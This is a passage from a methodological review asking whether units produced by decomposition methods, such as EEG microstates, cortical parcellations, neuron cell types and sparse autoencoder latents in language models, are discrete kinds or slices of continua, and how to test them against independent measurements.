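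A pluralist can accept both sets, but it is then hard to maintain that the brain passes through a single series of states that microstate analysis identifies. Hidden Markov states from MEG and EEG involved similar networks, whereas microstates from MEG did not correspond to the standard ones from EEG. Since both instruments recorded the same brains at the same time, the agreement is evidence for the hidden Markov states. The mismatch is weaker evidence against microstates, because MEG and EEG pick up currents with different orientations, and a map of one kind of field need not have a counterpart in the other.

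### Parcels that change with the task

For parcellations, the most interesting way to change the data is to change what the person is doing during the scan. In 2020, Mehraveh Salehi and colleagues divided one heavily scanned person's brain into parcels separately for rest and for each of several tasks, then repeated the analysis in two other datasets. The parcels reproducibly changed shape and size with the task. They concluded that no single functional atlas exists, even for one individual.

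The differences between tasks are reproducible, so noise can't explain them. They don't make the parcels artifacts either, because a task is a condition of the brain, not a setting of the algorithm. On Slater's account of kinds, a parcel could be a good unit for one task and not for another.

But a parcel can change even when the brain's regions do not. Suppose two neighbouring areas are permanently distinct. If a task drives both, their activity rises and falls together, and the algorithm puts them in one parcel. If a task drives only one, the algorithm separates them. Shared responses to the task could also move a boundary that the algorithm has drawn across a smooth gradient.

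Overlaying the borders found in many tasks can distinguish these cases. If the borders keep falling on the same set of lines, with only some of the lines appearing in each task, fixed small areas are combining in different ways. If borders appear in new places with each new task, there is probably no fixed set of areas at that scale. The work of Zhi and colleagues suggests that at least some borders are shared, since maps based on resting activity also separated regions that behaved differently across many tasks. Salehi's result is therefore strong evidence against treating one resting map as correct for every purpose, but weaker evidence that the borders themselves move.

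### Nested units and arbitrary cuts

The same reasoning gives a rule for changes in the number of units. Real units can form a hierarchy, so it is no objection to a coarse unit that a finer analysis divides it. The objection is that its borders move. *Once a real border has appeared, it should stay when the analyst asks for more units.*

When points are spread evenly from 0 to 1, k-means with two clusters puts a border at 1/2. With three clusters, the borders are at 1/3 and 2/3, and the one at 1/2 is gone. When the points instead form four tight clumps at 0, 1, 10 and 11, two clusters separate the pair at 0 and 1 from the pair at 10 and 11. Three clusters also divide one of the pairs, and four divide both, but the border between 1 and 10 remains. One has to check successive numbers of clusters, because doubling the number can mislead. On the evenly spread points, going from two clusters to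 four keeps the border at 1/2 and adds borders at 1/4 and 3/4, which looks exactly like a hierarchy.

The analyst must also run the decomposition separately for each number of units. The mouse brain atlas is perfectly nested only because its makers built it that way, so its nesting is not evidence that the levels are real. The rule differs slightly for SAEs. Because they can use several latents at once, a broad latent should remain alongside its narrower versions, and if the sparsity limit removes it, the test should include looser limits. A latent such as "blue square" has two parents, "blue" and "square", so it fits no simple hierarchy, and its status depends on whether both parents remain when the limit is relaxed.

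No field has settled on a number of units determined by the data alone. Researchers conventionally use four microstates, the number of cell types depends on a merging threshold, and users of parcellations choose the level of detail they need. Von Wegner and colleagues also had a technical reason to use the same number of microstates for every algorithm. The largest possible entropy of a sequence with $M$ labels is $\log M$, so entropies from algorithms that used different numbers would not have been directly comparable.

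SAE researchers usually set the number of units to a power of two that their computing budget allows. Kola Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed choosing the size and sparsity that give the shortest total description of the data. But as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out, that method can only compare SAEs that reconstruct the activations about equally well, so it cannot select the sparsity for an SAE of a given size.

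## Testing whether units are separate or slices of a continuum

A border between two units can stay in place under different settings and still cut through a continuum, for example if the data are unevenly spread. Researchers therefore have to look at the data near the border. If the units are separate, few data points should lie between them, and if the data are ordered in time or space, the change from one unit to the other should be abrupt.

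### What a gap can show

Suppose that two kinds are equally common, and that a measurement follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each. Their means are a distance $d$ apart, and the midpoint is at zero. The combined density is

$$f(x)=\tfrac12\,\varphi_\sigma\!\left(x-\tfrac d2\right)+\tfrac12\,\varphi_\sigma\!\left(x+\tfrac d2\right),$$

where $\varphi_\sigma$ is the bell curve. The density has two humps only if it dips at the midpoint, which requires $f''(0)>0$. That second derivative has the same sign as $d^2/4-\sigma^2$, so the means must be more than two standard deviations apart. At exactly two there is a single flat-topped hump, although a cut at the midpoint would classify 84% of cases correctly. The heights of men and women are a familiar example. The means differ by about 13 cm and the standard deviation within each sex is about 7 cm, so heights in a mixed crowd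 form roughly one hump.

A single hump therefore doesn't prove that there is only one kind. Combining measurements can help separate the kinds. If twenty genes vary independently within each kind and each gene's mean differs by one standard deviation between kinds, no single gene shows two humps, but a combined score separates the kinds by $\sqrt{20}\approx4.5$ standard deviations. However, an analyst who searches many genes for the clearest gap may find one even in a single population, so the gap has to reappear in cells that weren't used in the search.

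Incomplete sampling can also produce gaps. In 2018 Bosiljka Tasic and colleagues sequenced neurons from two areas at opposite ends of the mouse cortex and found that most types of excitatory neuron occurred in only one of them. When Zizhen Yao and colleagues sampled the whole cortex in 2021, they found large-scale graded variation. At least some of the earlier separation probably came from leaving out the cortex in between.

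### Maps that lie between microstates

Many microstate researchers define microstates as discrete. Schiller, Sperl and colleagues (2023), in *EEG Microstates in Social and Affective Neuroscience*, state that the brain's electrical field changes "in a step-wise manner rather than in a continuous one". Mishra, Englitz and Cohen (2020), in *EEG microstates as a continuous phenomenon*, tested this claim. They treated the voltages at any moment as a point in a space with one dimension per electrode, and the templates as directions in that space. They then compared each moment's distance from its own template with its distance from the others.

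If the states were separate, these two sets of distances would hardly overlap, but they overlapped a great deal. When the field was in the weakest 15% of its range, moments with the same label were often equally far from several templates. Separation improved when the field was strong, but it was still fairly poor. Analysts find the templates using peaks in global field power, many of which occur when the field is strong, though some fall in the weak range. Mishra and colleagues also measured how fast the signal moved through the space and concluded that each microstate changes gradually into the next.

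The result for weak fields is the weakest evidence against discrete states, because noise would make those labels uncertain even if the brain were in a definite state. Schiller and colleagues also say that field power is typically low during a transition. *EEG Microstate-Specific Functional Connectivity and Stroke-Related Alterations in Brain Dynamics* discards the lowest 15% of peaks to deal with this problem, but this doesn't address the more important finding, which is the poor separation at high power.

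Supporters of discrete states mostly rely on other evidence. *EEG Microstates in Altered States of Consciousness* (Bréchet and Michel, 2022) reports that a few maps explain 70 to 80% of the variance, and that each remains stable for about 80 to 150 milliseconds before rapidly switching to another. Michel and colleagues emphasise the consistency of the maps and the reliable differences in their durations between people. As earlier sections showed, a continuum can also produce high explained variance and reliable differences between people.

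Microstate durations depend partly on the analysis. Haydock, Kadir and colleagues (2025), in *EEG microstate syntax analysis*, explain that analysts often relabel very short microstates because they expect microstates to last longer. Relabelling a brief microstate D as part of a neighbouring C makes the sequence smoother, but the sequence then fits the EEG less well. Another method lets labels change only halfway between peaks of field power. With 20 peaks a second, the average microstate then can't be shorter than 50 milliseconds.

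Rapid switches at moments of low power don't require discrete states either. Consider a smooth oscillation made of two maps, $A$ and $B$, that are at right angles and equally strong:

$$V(t)=\cos(\omega t)\,A+0.2\,\sin(\omega t)\,B .$$

If we ignore polarity, this signal is closer to $A$ than to $B$ 87% of the time. At 10 cycles a second, it is closer to $B$ for about 6 milliseconds in every half-cycle, when the field is weakest. An analyst would see a stable map, a drop in power and a rapid change in pattern, although the equation contains no switch. This fits the finding that linear surrogates reproduce most of the usual microstate statistics.

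Gradual transitions are also ambiguous, because filtering smooths abrupt changes. A filter that passes a band $B$ hertz wide spreads a sudden change in an oscillation over roughly $0.7/B$ seconds. An alpha-band filter (8 to 13 hertz) spreads it over about 140 milliseconds, which is longer than most microstates last.

### Looking for clusters directly

von Wegner and Hermann (2026), in *Clustering without clusters*, examined two arguments for the existence of clusters. One is that the cluster centres are highly reproducible. The other relies on the *meta-criterion*, which combines several measures of clustering quality to recommend a number of clusters. They applied both to four simulated systems that move continuously and form no clusters. One was a model of excitatory and inhibitory neurons whose activity runs round a smooth closed ring.

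In 50 runs of each system, the meta-criterion usually selected between four and eight clusters, and the centres fell in much the same places every time. But the version used, from the microstate program Cartool, gives any number of clusters below four a score of zero. Since it can't select one cluster, its result is not evidence that there is more than one.

They then searched for gaps in 125,000 maps from the resting EEG of 50 people. They mainly used *persistent homology*, which is like drawing a small ball around each map, slowly enlarging all the balls, and counting the separate groups of touching balls. With four well-separated clusters, the count would stay at four over a wide range of ball sizes. Instead it fell steadily, as it did for the simulated systems. A clustering algorithm that looks for dense regions and can leave points unassigned also put all the maps in one cluster.

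This is good evidence against wide gaps between microstates. It is weaker evidence against distinct states that overlap, because overlapping groups can form a single peak, as the heights of men and women do when combined. Pooling data from 50 people could also fill gaps that exist in each person's data, since people's maps differ. Von Wegner and Hermann call their evidence preliminary.

The Lorenz system, one of their simulated systems, shows another limit of the test. It traces a shape like a butterfly, circling one wing several times before crossing to the other. The wings are joined, so the test correctly finds one connected structure, but one can still reasonably say that the system alternates between two modes. If the brain has states of this kind, the evidence for them must come from the timing of its activity.

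Haydock and colleagues favour a similar view, in which microstates are attractor points in a continuous space and a microstate's duration is the time the signal spends under one attractor's influence. They recommend comparing models built from microstate sequences with models of the continuous EEG, because labelling discards the differences between maps that share a label and the activity between the peaks. This is sound advice, but labelling a template doesn't show that it is an attractor. The signal should also stay near the template for longer than it does in linear surrogates.

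Keeping the similarities to all the templates can be useful in practice. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Evidence-Aware Framework for EEG Microstate Analysis*, replaced the single label with a set of shares,

$$p_k(t)=\frac{e_k(t)^g}{\sum_j e_j(t)^g},$$

where $e_k(t)$ is the evidence for template $k$ at time $t$. Raising $g$ moves the shares towards an ordinary label. If two templates have evidence of 0.70 and 0.68, their shares at $g=1$ are nearly equal, but the ordinary label records only the winner. *METER* (2026) notes that a modest change in the map can flip such a label, which may be one reason why transitions are so unreliable.

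Wu and colleagues measured how long the evidence for a state stayed strong, and compared this with ordinary state durations in two datasets on Alzheimer's disease and two on ageing. They defined the states in eight ways, giving 32 comparisons. At their main setting, this graded measure showed larger effects in all 32, although it improved classification only modestly. So the strength of the evidence, which ordinary durations ignore, carried useful information. But ignoring doubtful moments would also help if the states were discrete and measured with noise. The team also analysed only the alpha band, where filtering would hide an abrupt switch between states.

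### Cells between types

The evidence for separate units is much better for neurons, at least for broad families of cell types. In 2021 Federico Scala and colleagues studied more than 1,300 neurons from mouse motor cortex with *Patch-seq*, which records a cell's electrical activity and then sequences its RNA, and can also recover its shape. Broad families of transcriptomic types hardly overlapped in shape and electrical behaviour. Types within a family did overlap, and neighbouring types often had no clear border between them. However, the cells were spread over dozens of types, with few in each, so the study could have missed narrow gaps between types.

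Other brain regions also show a mixture of discrete types and continuous variation. In 2020 Geoffrey Stanley and colleagues divided the main neurons of the mouse striatum, a region involved in movement and reward, into four discrete types. Within each type, gene expression varied continuously with the cell's position. In 2018 Kenneth Harris and colleagues sorted 3,663 inhibitory neurons from the hippocampus into 10 major groups and 49 finer clusters, and found continuous variation both within and between classes. One variable predicted the expression of several genes across many types. It seemed to run from fast-firing cells that act close to a target neuron's body to slower cells that act on its distant branches.

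Cells can appear to lie between two types for technical reasons. Sequencing misses many transcripts, and when few are detected in a cell, those that distinguish the two types may be missing. Doublets, in which two cells are sequenced as one, also look intermediate. The evidence for a continuum is stronger when a cell's position along it predicts another property of the cell, as it does in the striatum.

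### Types and passing states

A continuum, or even a clear gap, may also reflect what cells are doing when researchers collect them. A cell normally keeps its *cell type* for most of its life, but its *cell state* can change within hours. Sequencing destroys the cell, so researchers can't watch it move from one cluster to another.

Researchers can instead change the conditions and see whether cells move between clusters. In 2018 Sinisa Hrvatin and colleagues kept mice in the dark for a week, exposed some of them to light for one or four hours, and sequenced cells from the visual cortex. Hundreds of genes changed their activity, and the changes differed between cell types. A clustering algorithm that gave these genes enough weight could have separated the cells of mice that had seen light from those of mice that hadn't. Neurons in the adult cortex don't divide, so if a cluster grew from 5%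 to 30% of neurons after an hour of light, the extra cells must have changed state.

Laboratory procedures can also create cell states. Samuel Marsh and colleagues reported in 2022 that separating brain tissue into single cells with warm enzymes, a common method, switches on a distinctive set of genes in microglia, the brain's immune cells. Drugs that block the production of new RNA and protein largely prevented this. Without that control, researchers could mistake stressed cells for a new type, and the result would replicate in every laboratory that used the same procedure.

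The distinction between states and types still depends partly on timescale. A change caused by a hormone or an injury may last for months, and nobody has a principled cutoff for when a state becomes a type. Slater's account allows this, since the degree of stability required varies between sciences.

### Gradients and borders in the cortex

The border of the primary visual cortex is one of the clearest in the brain. A pale stripe visible to the naked eye runs through this area and stops abruptly at its edge. The map of the visual field also reverses there. As you move across the area towards the border, the part of the visual field that neurons respond to shifts smoothly in one direction, and beyond the border it shifts back. So the area isn't uniform inside, even though its border is sharp.

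A gradient describes other parts of the cortex better. In 2016 Daniel Margulies and colleagues compared connectivity fingerprints across the cortex and gave locations with similar fingerprints similar coordinates. The main coordinate ran from the primary sensory and motor areas to the default mode network, a set of regions more active when people remember or daydream than when they attend to the outside world.

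A method for finding gradients can also produce them from noise. In 2023 the neuroscientists David M. Watson and Timothy Andrews applied a related method to white noise. After they smoothed the noise in the usual way or transferred it to a standard brain, the method produced gradients within many regions that looked much like those from real scans. Gradients across the whole brain seemed less vulnerable to this problem, but they depended on details of the analysis.

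Averaging over people can also make a sharp border look gradual. If every person has an abrupt border, but its position varies between people with a standard deviation of 5 mm, the group average takes about 13 mm to go from 10% to 90% of the difference between the two sides. A gradual change in a group map is therefore weak evidence that the change is gradual in any one brain, and it is better to look for gradients in individuals scanned for many hours each.

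Sharp borders describe the edges of primary areas well, but gradients often work better for the association cortex, which combines information from several senses. The choice also depends on the measurement. Thomas Yeo's maps of resting activity divide the visual cortex into regions for central and peripheral vision, and this division cuts across the border of the primary visual area. A parcellation can therefore miss a sharp border and draw another through a smooth gradient.

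### Curved features in networks

An SAE has a similar problem if a network represents a variable along a curve. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B represent the days of the week in one circle and the months in another. They found the circles in GPT-2 and Mistral by grouping SAE latents with similar directions and plotting the activations that each group reconstructed.

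Engels and colleagues call a feature with several dimensions *irreducible* if it doesn't split into independent parts and isn't a mixture of parts that never occur together. A circle qualifies because its two coordinates depend on each other. For example, if one is at its maximum, the other must be zero.

Suppose that a representation is spread evenly around a circle of radius one, and that an SAE describes each point with one of $n$ evenly spaced latents. The average squared error is

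$$E(n)=\frac12\left(1-\frac{\sin(2\pi/n)}{2\pi/n}\right)\approx\frac{\pi^2}{3n^2}.$$

If only one latent can be active at a time, four latents explain 82% of the variance in points on the circle, eight explain 95% and sixteen nearly 99%. Each doubling cuts the error to about a quarter, and nothing in the circle favours one number over another. Every latent would respond to a narrow range of values and be easy to interpret, but the number of latents would depend on the size of the dictionary. If two latents could be active at once, three would be enough to describe every point exactly. Dorrell's result implies that an L1 penalty would still favour more than three.

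Character counts are a better example of a continuum than weekdays, since seven words can produce seven separate points on a circle. In 2025 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains, and it represents this number along a curve in a low-dimensional space. Dictionary learning described the curve with latents that were each active over a range of character counts. These ranges overlapped, so the latents are better understood as positions along one variable than as separate features.

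Curves may also use up latents that could have represented something else. Eric Michaud, Liv Gorton and Tom McGrath showed in 2025, using a mathematical model of how SAEs allocate latents, that an SAE can keep adding latents to common curves instead of learning rarer features. This happens if each extra latent on a curve continues to reduce the error by more than a first latent for a rare feature would. The SAE then finds far fewer features than it has latents. They left open whether this happens in real SAEs.

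In Gerasimov and colleagues' synthetic experiment, every SAE found the same plane but divided it differently. This suggests a way to recognise latents that are slices of a continuum. If latents are slices of a curve, each run should find the same curve but place the borders between latents differently. Inputs with intermediate values should also activate neighbouring latents together, if the sparsity limit allows it.

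### Coarse and fine divisions

Where researchers have tested both coarse and fine divisions, the coarse ones are usually better supported. Families of cortical neurons are separate, but the types within them often aren't. Similarly, a model's circle for weekdays is distinct from its circle for months, even if the latents along a curve are arbitrary slices of it.

The rule has exceptions. The retina has discrete cell types even at a fine level. In 2016 Karthik Shekhar and colleagues sorted about 25,000 mouse bipolar cells, which carry signals from the light receptors to the retina's output neurons, into 15 types. These included every type researchers had already identified by other means. In the cortex, one small area can have a sharper edge than a network that covers several lobes. Microstates don't fit the rule either, because von Wegner and Hermann found no gap that would support even a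 division into two.

Measurement noise may also explain part of the pattern. Coarse units differ more from each other than fine units do, so the same amount of noise hides the gaps between fine units first. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, two families whose means are 6 apart show a clear gap, while two types whose means are 1.5 apart show none, even if both pairs are equally discrete underneath. A clear gap between coarse units is therefore stronger evidence that they are separate than a missing gap between fine units is that they form a continuum.

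## Checking units against measurements the method did not use

A clear gap between two clusters can still come from the instrument or the preparation, as the stressed microglia and the vertical microstate map show. To rule this out, researchers can look for the same unit with a measurement that the decomposition did not use.

### When agreement counts

In 1981 the philosopher of biology William Wimsatt called a thing *robust* if people can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways, and treated robustness as a mark of what is real. He also warned that methods that seem independent may not be. For example, natural selection between groups was weak in a whole series of mathematical models, but the models shared simplifying assumptions that made it weak.

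A small calculation shows how much independence matters. Suppose each of two methods reports a border 90% of the time when there is one and 20% of the time when there isn't. If their errors are independent, a border that both report favours a real border by a factor of

$$\frac{0.9^2}{0.2^2}\approx 20.$$

If the two methods always succeed and fail together, the factor is $0.9/0.2=4.5$, which is what one method gives by itself.

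One can judge whether a second method is independent of the original by listing the ways the original could have produced the unit by mistake and asking whether each would also mislead the second. It helps if the second method uses a different instrument, measures a different physical property and makes different assumptions about the form of the units. If the units came from k-means clustering of EEG, a second EEG recording analysed the same way differs in none of these respects. MEG is a different instrument, but it responds to the same currents in the brain. A person's report of what they were thinking differs in all three respects. Agreement is weaker evidence if researchers looked at the second measurement while choosing the units, because they may have selected units that matched it.

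Even fully independent agreement doesn't show that units are separate. Suppose gene expression and firing both vary smoothly, each following a bell curve, with a correlation of $r$ between them. If we cut both at the mean, the two cuts put a cell on the same side with probability

$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

For $r=0.9$ this is 86%, so firing would "predict" the two gene types very well even though neither measurement has a gap. Such agreement shows that the variation is real, but tests for gaps are needed to show whether it forms separate types.

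### Genes, firing and shape in one neuron

Patch-seq allows such a comparison for single neurons. The researcher seals a fine glass pipette onto a neuron in a living slice of brain, injects steps of current and records how the cell fires. Meanwhile, a dye spreads from the pipette through the cell's branches so that the researcher can later trace the cell's shape under a microscope. The researcher then sucks out some of the cell's contents, usually including the nucleus, and sequences the RNA.

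Gouwens, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Integrated Morphoelectric and Transcriptomic Classification of Cortical GABAergic Cells*, measured the firing and RNA of 4,270 inhibitory neurons from the mouse visual cortex and reconstructed the shapes of 517. They used each cell's RNA to match it to one of 60 types that an earlier study had defined in other cells without using firing or shape.

A classifier given only a cell's firing identified its broad family more than 90% of the time and its fine type about 61% of the time. A classifier given only the cell's shape identified the fine type about 40% of the time. With both kinds of information, the correct type out of 38 was identified 62% of the time. Guessing would be right less than 3% of the time if the types were equally common.

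Classifiers based on firing might predict the fine types more accurately if the type labels were cleaner. The pipette picks up RNA from neighbouring cells and misses some transcripts. Even among the cells with the clearest RNA, two ways of assigning the type gave the same result for only 79%, so no classifier based on firing could be expected to get close to 100%.

Gouwens and colleagues also grouped the cells by shape and firing alone, without using the genes. The broad families were again mostly separate, but most of the fine types were spread over several groups, and most groups contained several types. The team then merged overlapping types and groups into 28 combined types, which a classifier using shape and firing identified about 78% of the time. This accuracy is less impressive than it looks because there were fewer types to choose from, as the team points out, and shape and firing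 had helped to define them.

*Phenotypic variation of transcriptomic cell types in mouse motor cortex* (Scala, Kobak and colleagues, 2020), the Patch-seq study described earlier, found the same pattern in another part of the cortex. The families were distinct, but the types within them blurred together. A model using 25 genes accounted for 38% of the variance in 17 firing properties of cells it had not been fitted to. Across 200 pairs of types from the same family, types with more similar gene expression also fired more similarly, with a correlation of 0.60. So the fine types carry real information about firing, but the correlation would also appear if gene expression and firing varied together along a smooth gradient.

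A few fine-grained types clearly match measurements the method did not use. Anatomists had long recognised chandelier cells by their shape, with rows of contacts on the axons of other neurons, and in both studies these cells belonged to a type with distinct gene expression. Other cells match poorly, such as Sst Tac1 Htr1d neurons, which belong to one family by their gene expression but fire much like neurons of another family. *CAJAL enables analysis and integration of single-cell morphological data using metric geometry* reanalyses the motor cortex cells and finds that the dendrites of neurons projecting out of the cortex vary a great deal without corresponding differences in gene expression.

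Damage to a cell could make both its firing and its RNA abnormal, so the two Patch-seq measurements are not fully independent. But damage is unlikely to explain why healthy-looking neurons fall into the same families that researchers had found by sequencing cells from other mice.

### Cell types in the wiring diagram

In April 2025 the MICrONS project published an electron microscopy reconstruction of about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex. The images show each neuron's shape and its connections (synapses) with other neurons, but not its genes.

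Gamlin, Schneider-Mizell and colleagues (2025), in *Connectomics of predicted Sst transcriptomic types in mouse visual cortex*, trained a classifier on the shapes of Patch-seq cells, whose gene expression is known, and used it to predict the combined types of neurons in the reconstruction from their shapes. They then tested whether cells of different predicted types also connect differently. An earlier version of the study, *Integrating EM and Patch-seq data*, gives details for 16 Martinotti cells, a kind of inhibitory neuron whose axon extends up to the top layer of the cortex. Fourteen of them fell into three types, each with at least three cells.

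| Predicted type | Cells | Average output synapses | Preferred excitatory target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sst-MET-8 | 3 | 9,046 | Layer 4 neurons (62% of synapses) |
| Sst-MET-4 | 5 | 2,181 | Layer 2/3 neurons (38%), then layer 5 neurons that project within the cortex (26%) |
| Sst-MET-6 | 6 | 1,510 | Layer 2/3 neurons (36%), then layer 5 neurons that project outside it (22%) |

Part of this agreement is automatic, because the classifier used the axon's position to assign the type, and a neuron can only contact cells that its axon reaches. An axon that fills layer 4, for example, will mostly contact cells in layer 4. The comparison between Sst-MET-4 and Sst-MET-6 is more informative, because both send axons to layers 1 and 5 but prefer different partners in layer 5. This evidence is promising, but it comes from eleven cells in one mouse, and one cell had the opposite preference from the rest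 of its type. Nobody measured genes in these cells, so the evidence links wiring to shape directly but to genes only by inference.

Schneider-Mizell, Bodor and colleagues, in *Cell-type-specific inhibitory circuitry from a connectomic census of mouse visual cortex*, classified inhibitory neurons by which parts of other cells they contact. In a column of 1,352 neurons, they obtained four groups that roughly match the main molecular families, but not one to one. For example, cells that contact the bodies of excitatory neurons come from at least two molecular families. The number of groups was fixed in advance, because the team trained the classifier on examples that experts had already sorted into four groups. They also found a set that nobody had built in, made up of inhibitory neurons that specialise in contacting basket cells, which are themselves inhibitory.

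The same study found that inhibitory neurons of quite different kinds often converge on the same excitatory targets. The Transmitter's *inhibitory cells work in concert to orchestrate neuronal activity in mouse brain* quotes Nuno Maçarico da Costa, one of the study's senior researchers, on this point. Classifying neurons by target would therefore group them differently than classifying them by genes. This fits pluralism about kinds, and it means that a mismatch between wiring and genes doesn't automatically count against either classification.

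Shape alone recovers the broad classes of excitatory neurons and little else. *An unsupervised map of excitatory neuron dendritic morphology* (Weis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to summarise the dendrites of each of 32,571 neurons in 32 numbers. The summaries separated most of the broad classes that experts had assigned by each cell's layer and where its axon goes, although the network had received neither. Two classes in layer 6 were partly mixed.

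Weis and colleagues then clustered the summaries many times, varying the starting point and the number of clusters. If there were clear clusters, the runs should agree best at the right number, but no number stood out. With 20 clusters, the agreement was 0.63, on a scale where 1 means identical clusterings and 0 means chance agreement. Simulated data with 20 heavily overlapping clusters gave 0.62. The main exception was a class of large layer 5 neurons that project outside the cortex, which was well separated from its neighbours.

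Other parts of the cell also carry information about its type. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, the project's overview, reports that features of the cell body and nucleus were enough to tell basket cells from bipolar cells. In the fruit fly, researchers have tried to recover types from connections alone. Neuroscience News' *Identifying Neurons by Connectivity, Not Shape* reports that one such algorithm, given no labelled examples, was about 70% accurate in the visual system and 52% accurate in the whole brain. These figures are high for thousands of types, but researchers had already used connections to help define many of the fly's types.

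### Cortical areas from several kinds of scan

In 2016, Matthew Glasser and colleagues divided the human cortex into areas using scans of 210 young adults from the Human Connectome Project. They compared four properties across the cortex: its thickness, an estimate of its myelin (the fatty insulation of nerve fibres), its activity during tasks and its connectivity at rest. An algorithm found places where a property changed sharply, and two anatomists decided which of these changes to accept as borders. A border normally had to appear in at least two kinds of measurement. This produced 180 areas in each hemisphere, 97 of which the team counted as new.

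The team then trained a classifier to recognise each area by its combination of properties and applied it to people whose scans had not contributed to the map. It detected 96.6% of the areas, and it could find areas that lay in unusual places in some people. This is a good test of stability and shows that the map is more than an average. But the classifier used the same properties that had defined the areas, so it isn't an independent measurement. It could also learn to find the middle third of a smooth gradient, because that third has its own typical range of values in everyone. Training the same classifier on a map with arbitrary borders would show how much of the 96.6% depends on the borders being right.

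The agreement between different scans is better evidence. Myelin and blood oxygenation are different physical properties, and no obvious error in measuring one would produce a border at the same place in the other. But the scans used the same scanner, the same people and the same method of aligning one person's cortex with another's, and task activity and resting connectivity both depend on blood flow. The anatomists also knew the earlier maps, so some of their decisions probably favoured borders they expected.

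Maps made from slices of brain after death are more independent. Moghimi, Dang and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Review on MR Based Human Brain Parcellation Methods* that many anatomical atlases rely on the brain's folds because ordinary structural MRI can't show how cells are arranged. A microscope shows the arrangement directly. In the visual cortex, the methods agree well. Researchers find the border between the primary visual area and its neighbour in much the same place whether they use cell layers or the map of the visual field in fMRI, and myelin separates these two areas from higher ones.

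Different measurements sometimes imply different borders. In the hippocampus, the arrangement of cells changes from the inner side to the outer, while long-range connectivity changes from front to back, so borders based on one would run at right angles to borders based on the other. In the strip of cortex that controls movement, resting connectivity separates the hand region from the face region, whereas cell layers separate whole areas that each contain both. Glasser's team used the areas as units and recorded the body parts as subdivisions, which was a reasonable choice but not one the measurements determined.

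### Whether atlases describe the same networks

To compare networks across studies, researchers need to know whether they use the same name for the same network. In 2023, Uddin, Betzel and colleagues reported a survey on this in *Controversies and progress on standardization of large-scale brain network nomenclature*. Brain-imaging researchers named the network in each of 93 pictures, which were mixed with seven decoys. The 25 pictures with the most agreement showed only three networks: the somatomotor, visual and default mode networks. Agreement was much lower for pictures called "salience" or "fronto-parietal". But the default mode network was also the most common answer for six of the 25 pictures with the least agreement.

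Only 77 of the 611 people who answered at least one question finished the survey. It also measures naming, and two people can recognise the same network but call it different things. Still, if a paper reports that a unit matches "the salience network", the reader can't be sure which part of the cortex that is.

Measuring the overlap avoids the names. In 2025 Ru Kong and colleagues released the Network Correspondence Toolbox, which compares a researcher's map with the networks in many published atlases. It uses the Dice coefficient,

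$$D=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the sets of locations in the two networks. $D$ is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they don't touch. As in the rotation test for parcels, rotated copies of a map show how much overlap to expect by chance. This makes disagreement visible, but a high overlap with ten atlases is not ten confirmations, since most of the atlases come from resting fMRI and some share participants.

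### Microstates, fMRI and thoughts

fMRI offers a way to check microstates against a different physical signal, and researchers can record it at the same time as EEG. The two signals have very different speeds. Blood flow responds over several seconds, during which dozens of microstates pass. Researchers therefore can't ask what fMRI shows during one microstate C. They ask whether activity somewhere in the brain is higher after seconds that contained more of C.

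In 2010 Juliane Britz, Dimitri Van De Ville and Christoph Michel found a different network for each of the four standard maps. Other studies support some of these links and contradict others:

| Microstate | Britz and colleagues, fMRI | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| A | Regions for speech sounds | Increased when people visualised, compared with thinking in words (Milz, 2016) |
| B | Visual regions | Increased when people thought in words, compared with visualising (Milz, 2016) |
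| C | Salience network | Estimated sources in the default mode network (Custo, 2017); decreased during mental arithmetic (Seitzman, 2017) |
| D | Attention network | Increased during mental arithmetic (Seitzman, 2017) |

The evidence for D is consistent. For A and B, the results of Patricia Milz and colleagues are roughly the reverse of what the fMRI study would lead one to expect. The disagreement about C is serious because the two networks in question are often active at different times. One explanation is that an analysis with four maps merges two patterns that Anna Custo and colleagues kept apart by using seven. If so, the meaning of C depends on how many maps the analyst chose, a dependence that an independent measurement was supposed to rule out.

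Custo's estimates are also less independent than the fMRI results, because they come from the same EEG. Calculating which regions could have produced the voltages requires assumptions about the head and the sources.

People's reports of their experience are independent of the EEG, although they are imprecise. In 1998, Dietrich Lehmann and colleagues interrupted people at random moments and asked what they had just been thinking. On average, the last microstate before the interruption had a different map for visual images than for abstract thoughts. In 2026, Anthony Zanesco and colleagues followed changes in spontaneous thought during rest. The Jha Lab, which ran the study, reports that shifts in what people were thinking were associated with changes in microstate dynamics, including the transitions between microstates.

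Microstate measures therefore track something about people's experience, but perhaps not because the brain has microstates. Drowsiness changes what people think about, the strength of the alpha rhythm and activity in many networks, so a smooth change in alertness could link microstates to both fMRI and experience. To test this, microstates could be compared with simpler descriptions of the same EEG, such as alpha power at each electrode. If microstates predict fMRI or thoughts no better than these do, the agreement is evidence that the EEG signal is meaningful, but not that it should be divided into states.

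### An independent measurement for a network

An independent measurement is harder to define for a language model. An SAE is trained on the model's activations, so explaining a latent from the texts that activate it, or testing it with a probe, relies on the same activations.

Olshausen and Field's dictionary for photographs had a better check, because researchers could compare it with electrode recordings from the visual cortex of animals. The two methods were very unlikely to produce the same error. The nearest equivalent for a network may be its weights, which determine the activations but are not used to train an SAE. In 2025 Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues introduced a method that divides a network's weights into components, and it recovered the known features of small artificial networks. If components found this way in a language model corresponded to SAE latents, that would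 be better evidence that the latents are real than most of what exists now.

Most researchers have looked instead for the same features in separately trained models. They can't compare directions, because two models have unrelated coordinates. They run both models on the same text and match each latent $i$ of model A to the latent of model B whose activity correlates with it most:

$$m_i=\max_j\,\mathrm{corr}_t\bigl(z^A_i(t),\,z^B_j(t)\bigr),$$

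where $t$ runs over the tokens. In 2024 Michael Lan, Philip Torr and colleagues paired latents like this across models from the Pythia and Gemma families. They then tested whether the paired latents are arranged similarly in the two models, allowing for a change of coordinates. The similarity was well above that of randomly paired latents, especially in the middle layers. Junxuan Wang and colleagues compared a transformer with Mamba, a model built on a different principle, and found close matches for many latents there too.

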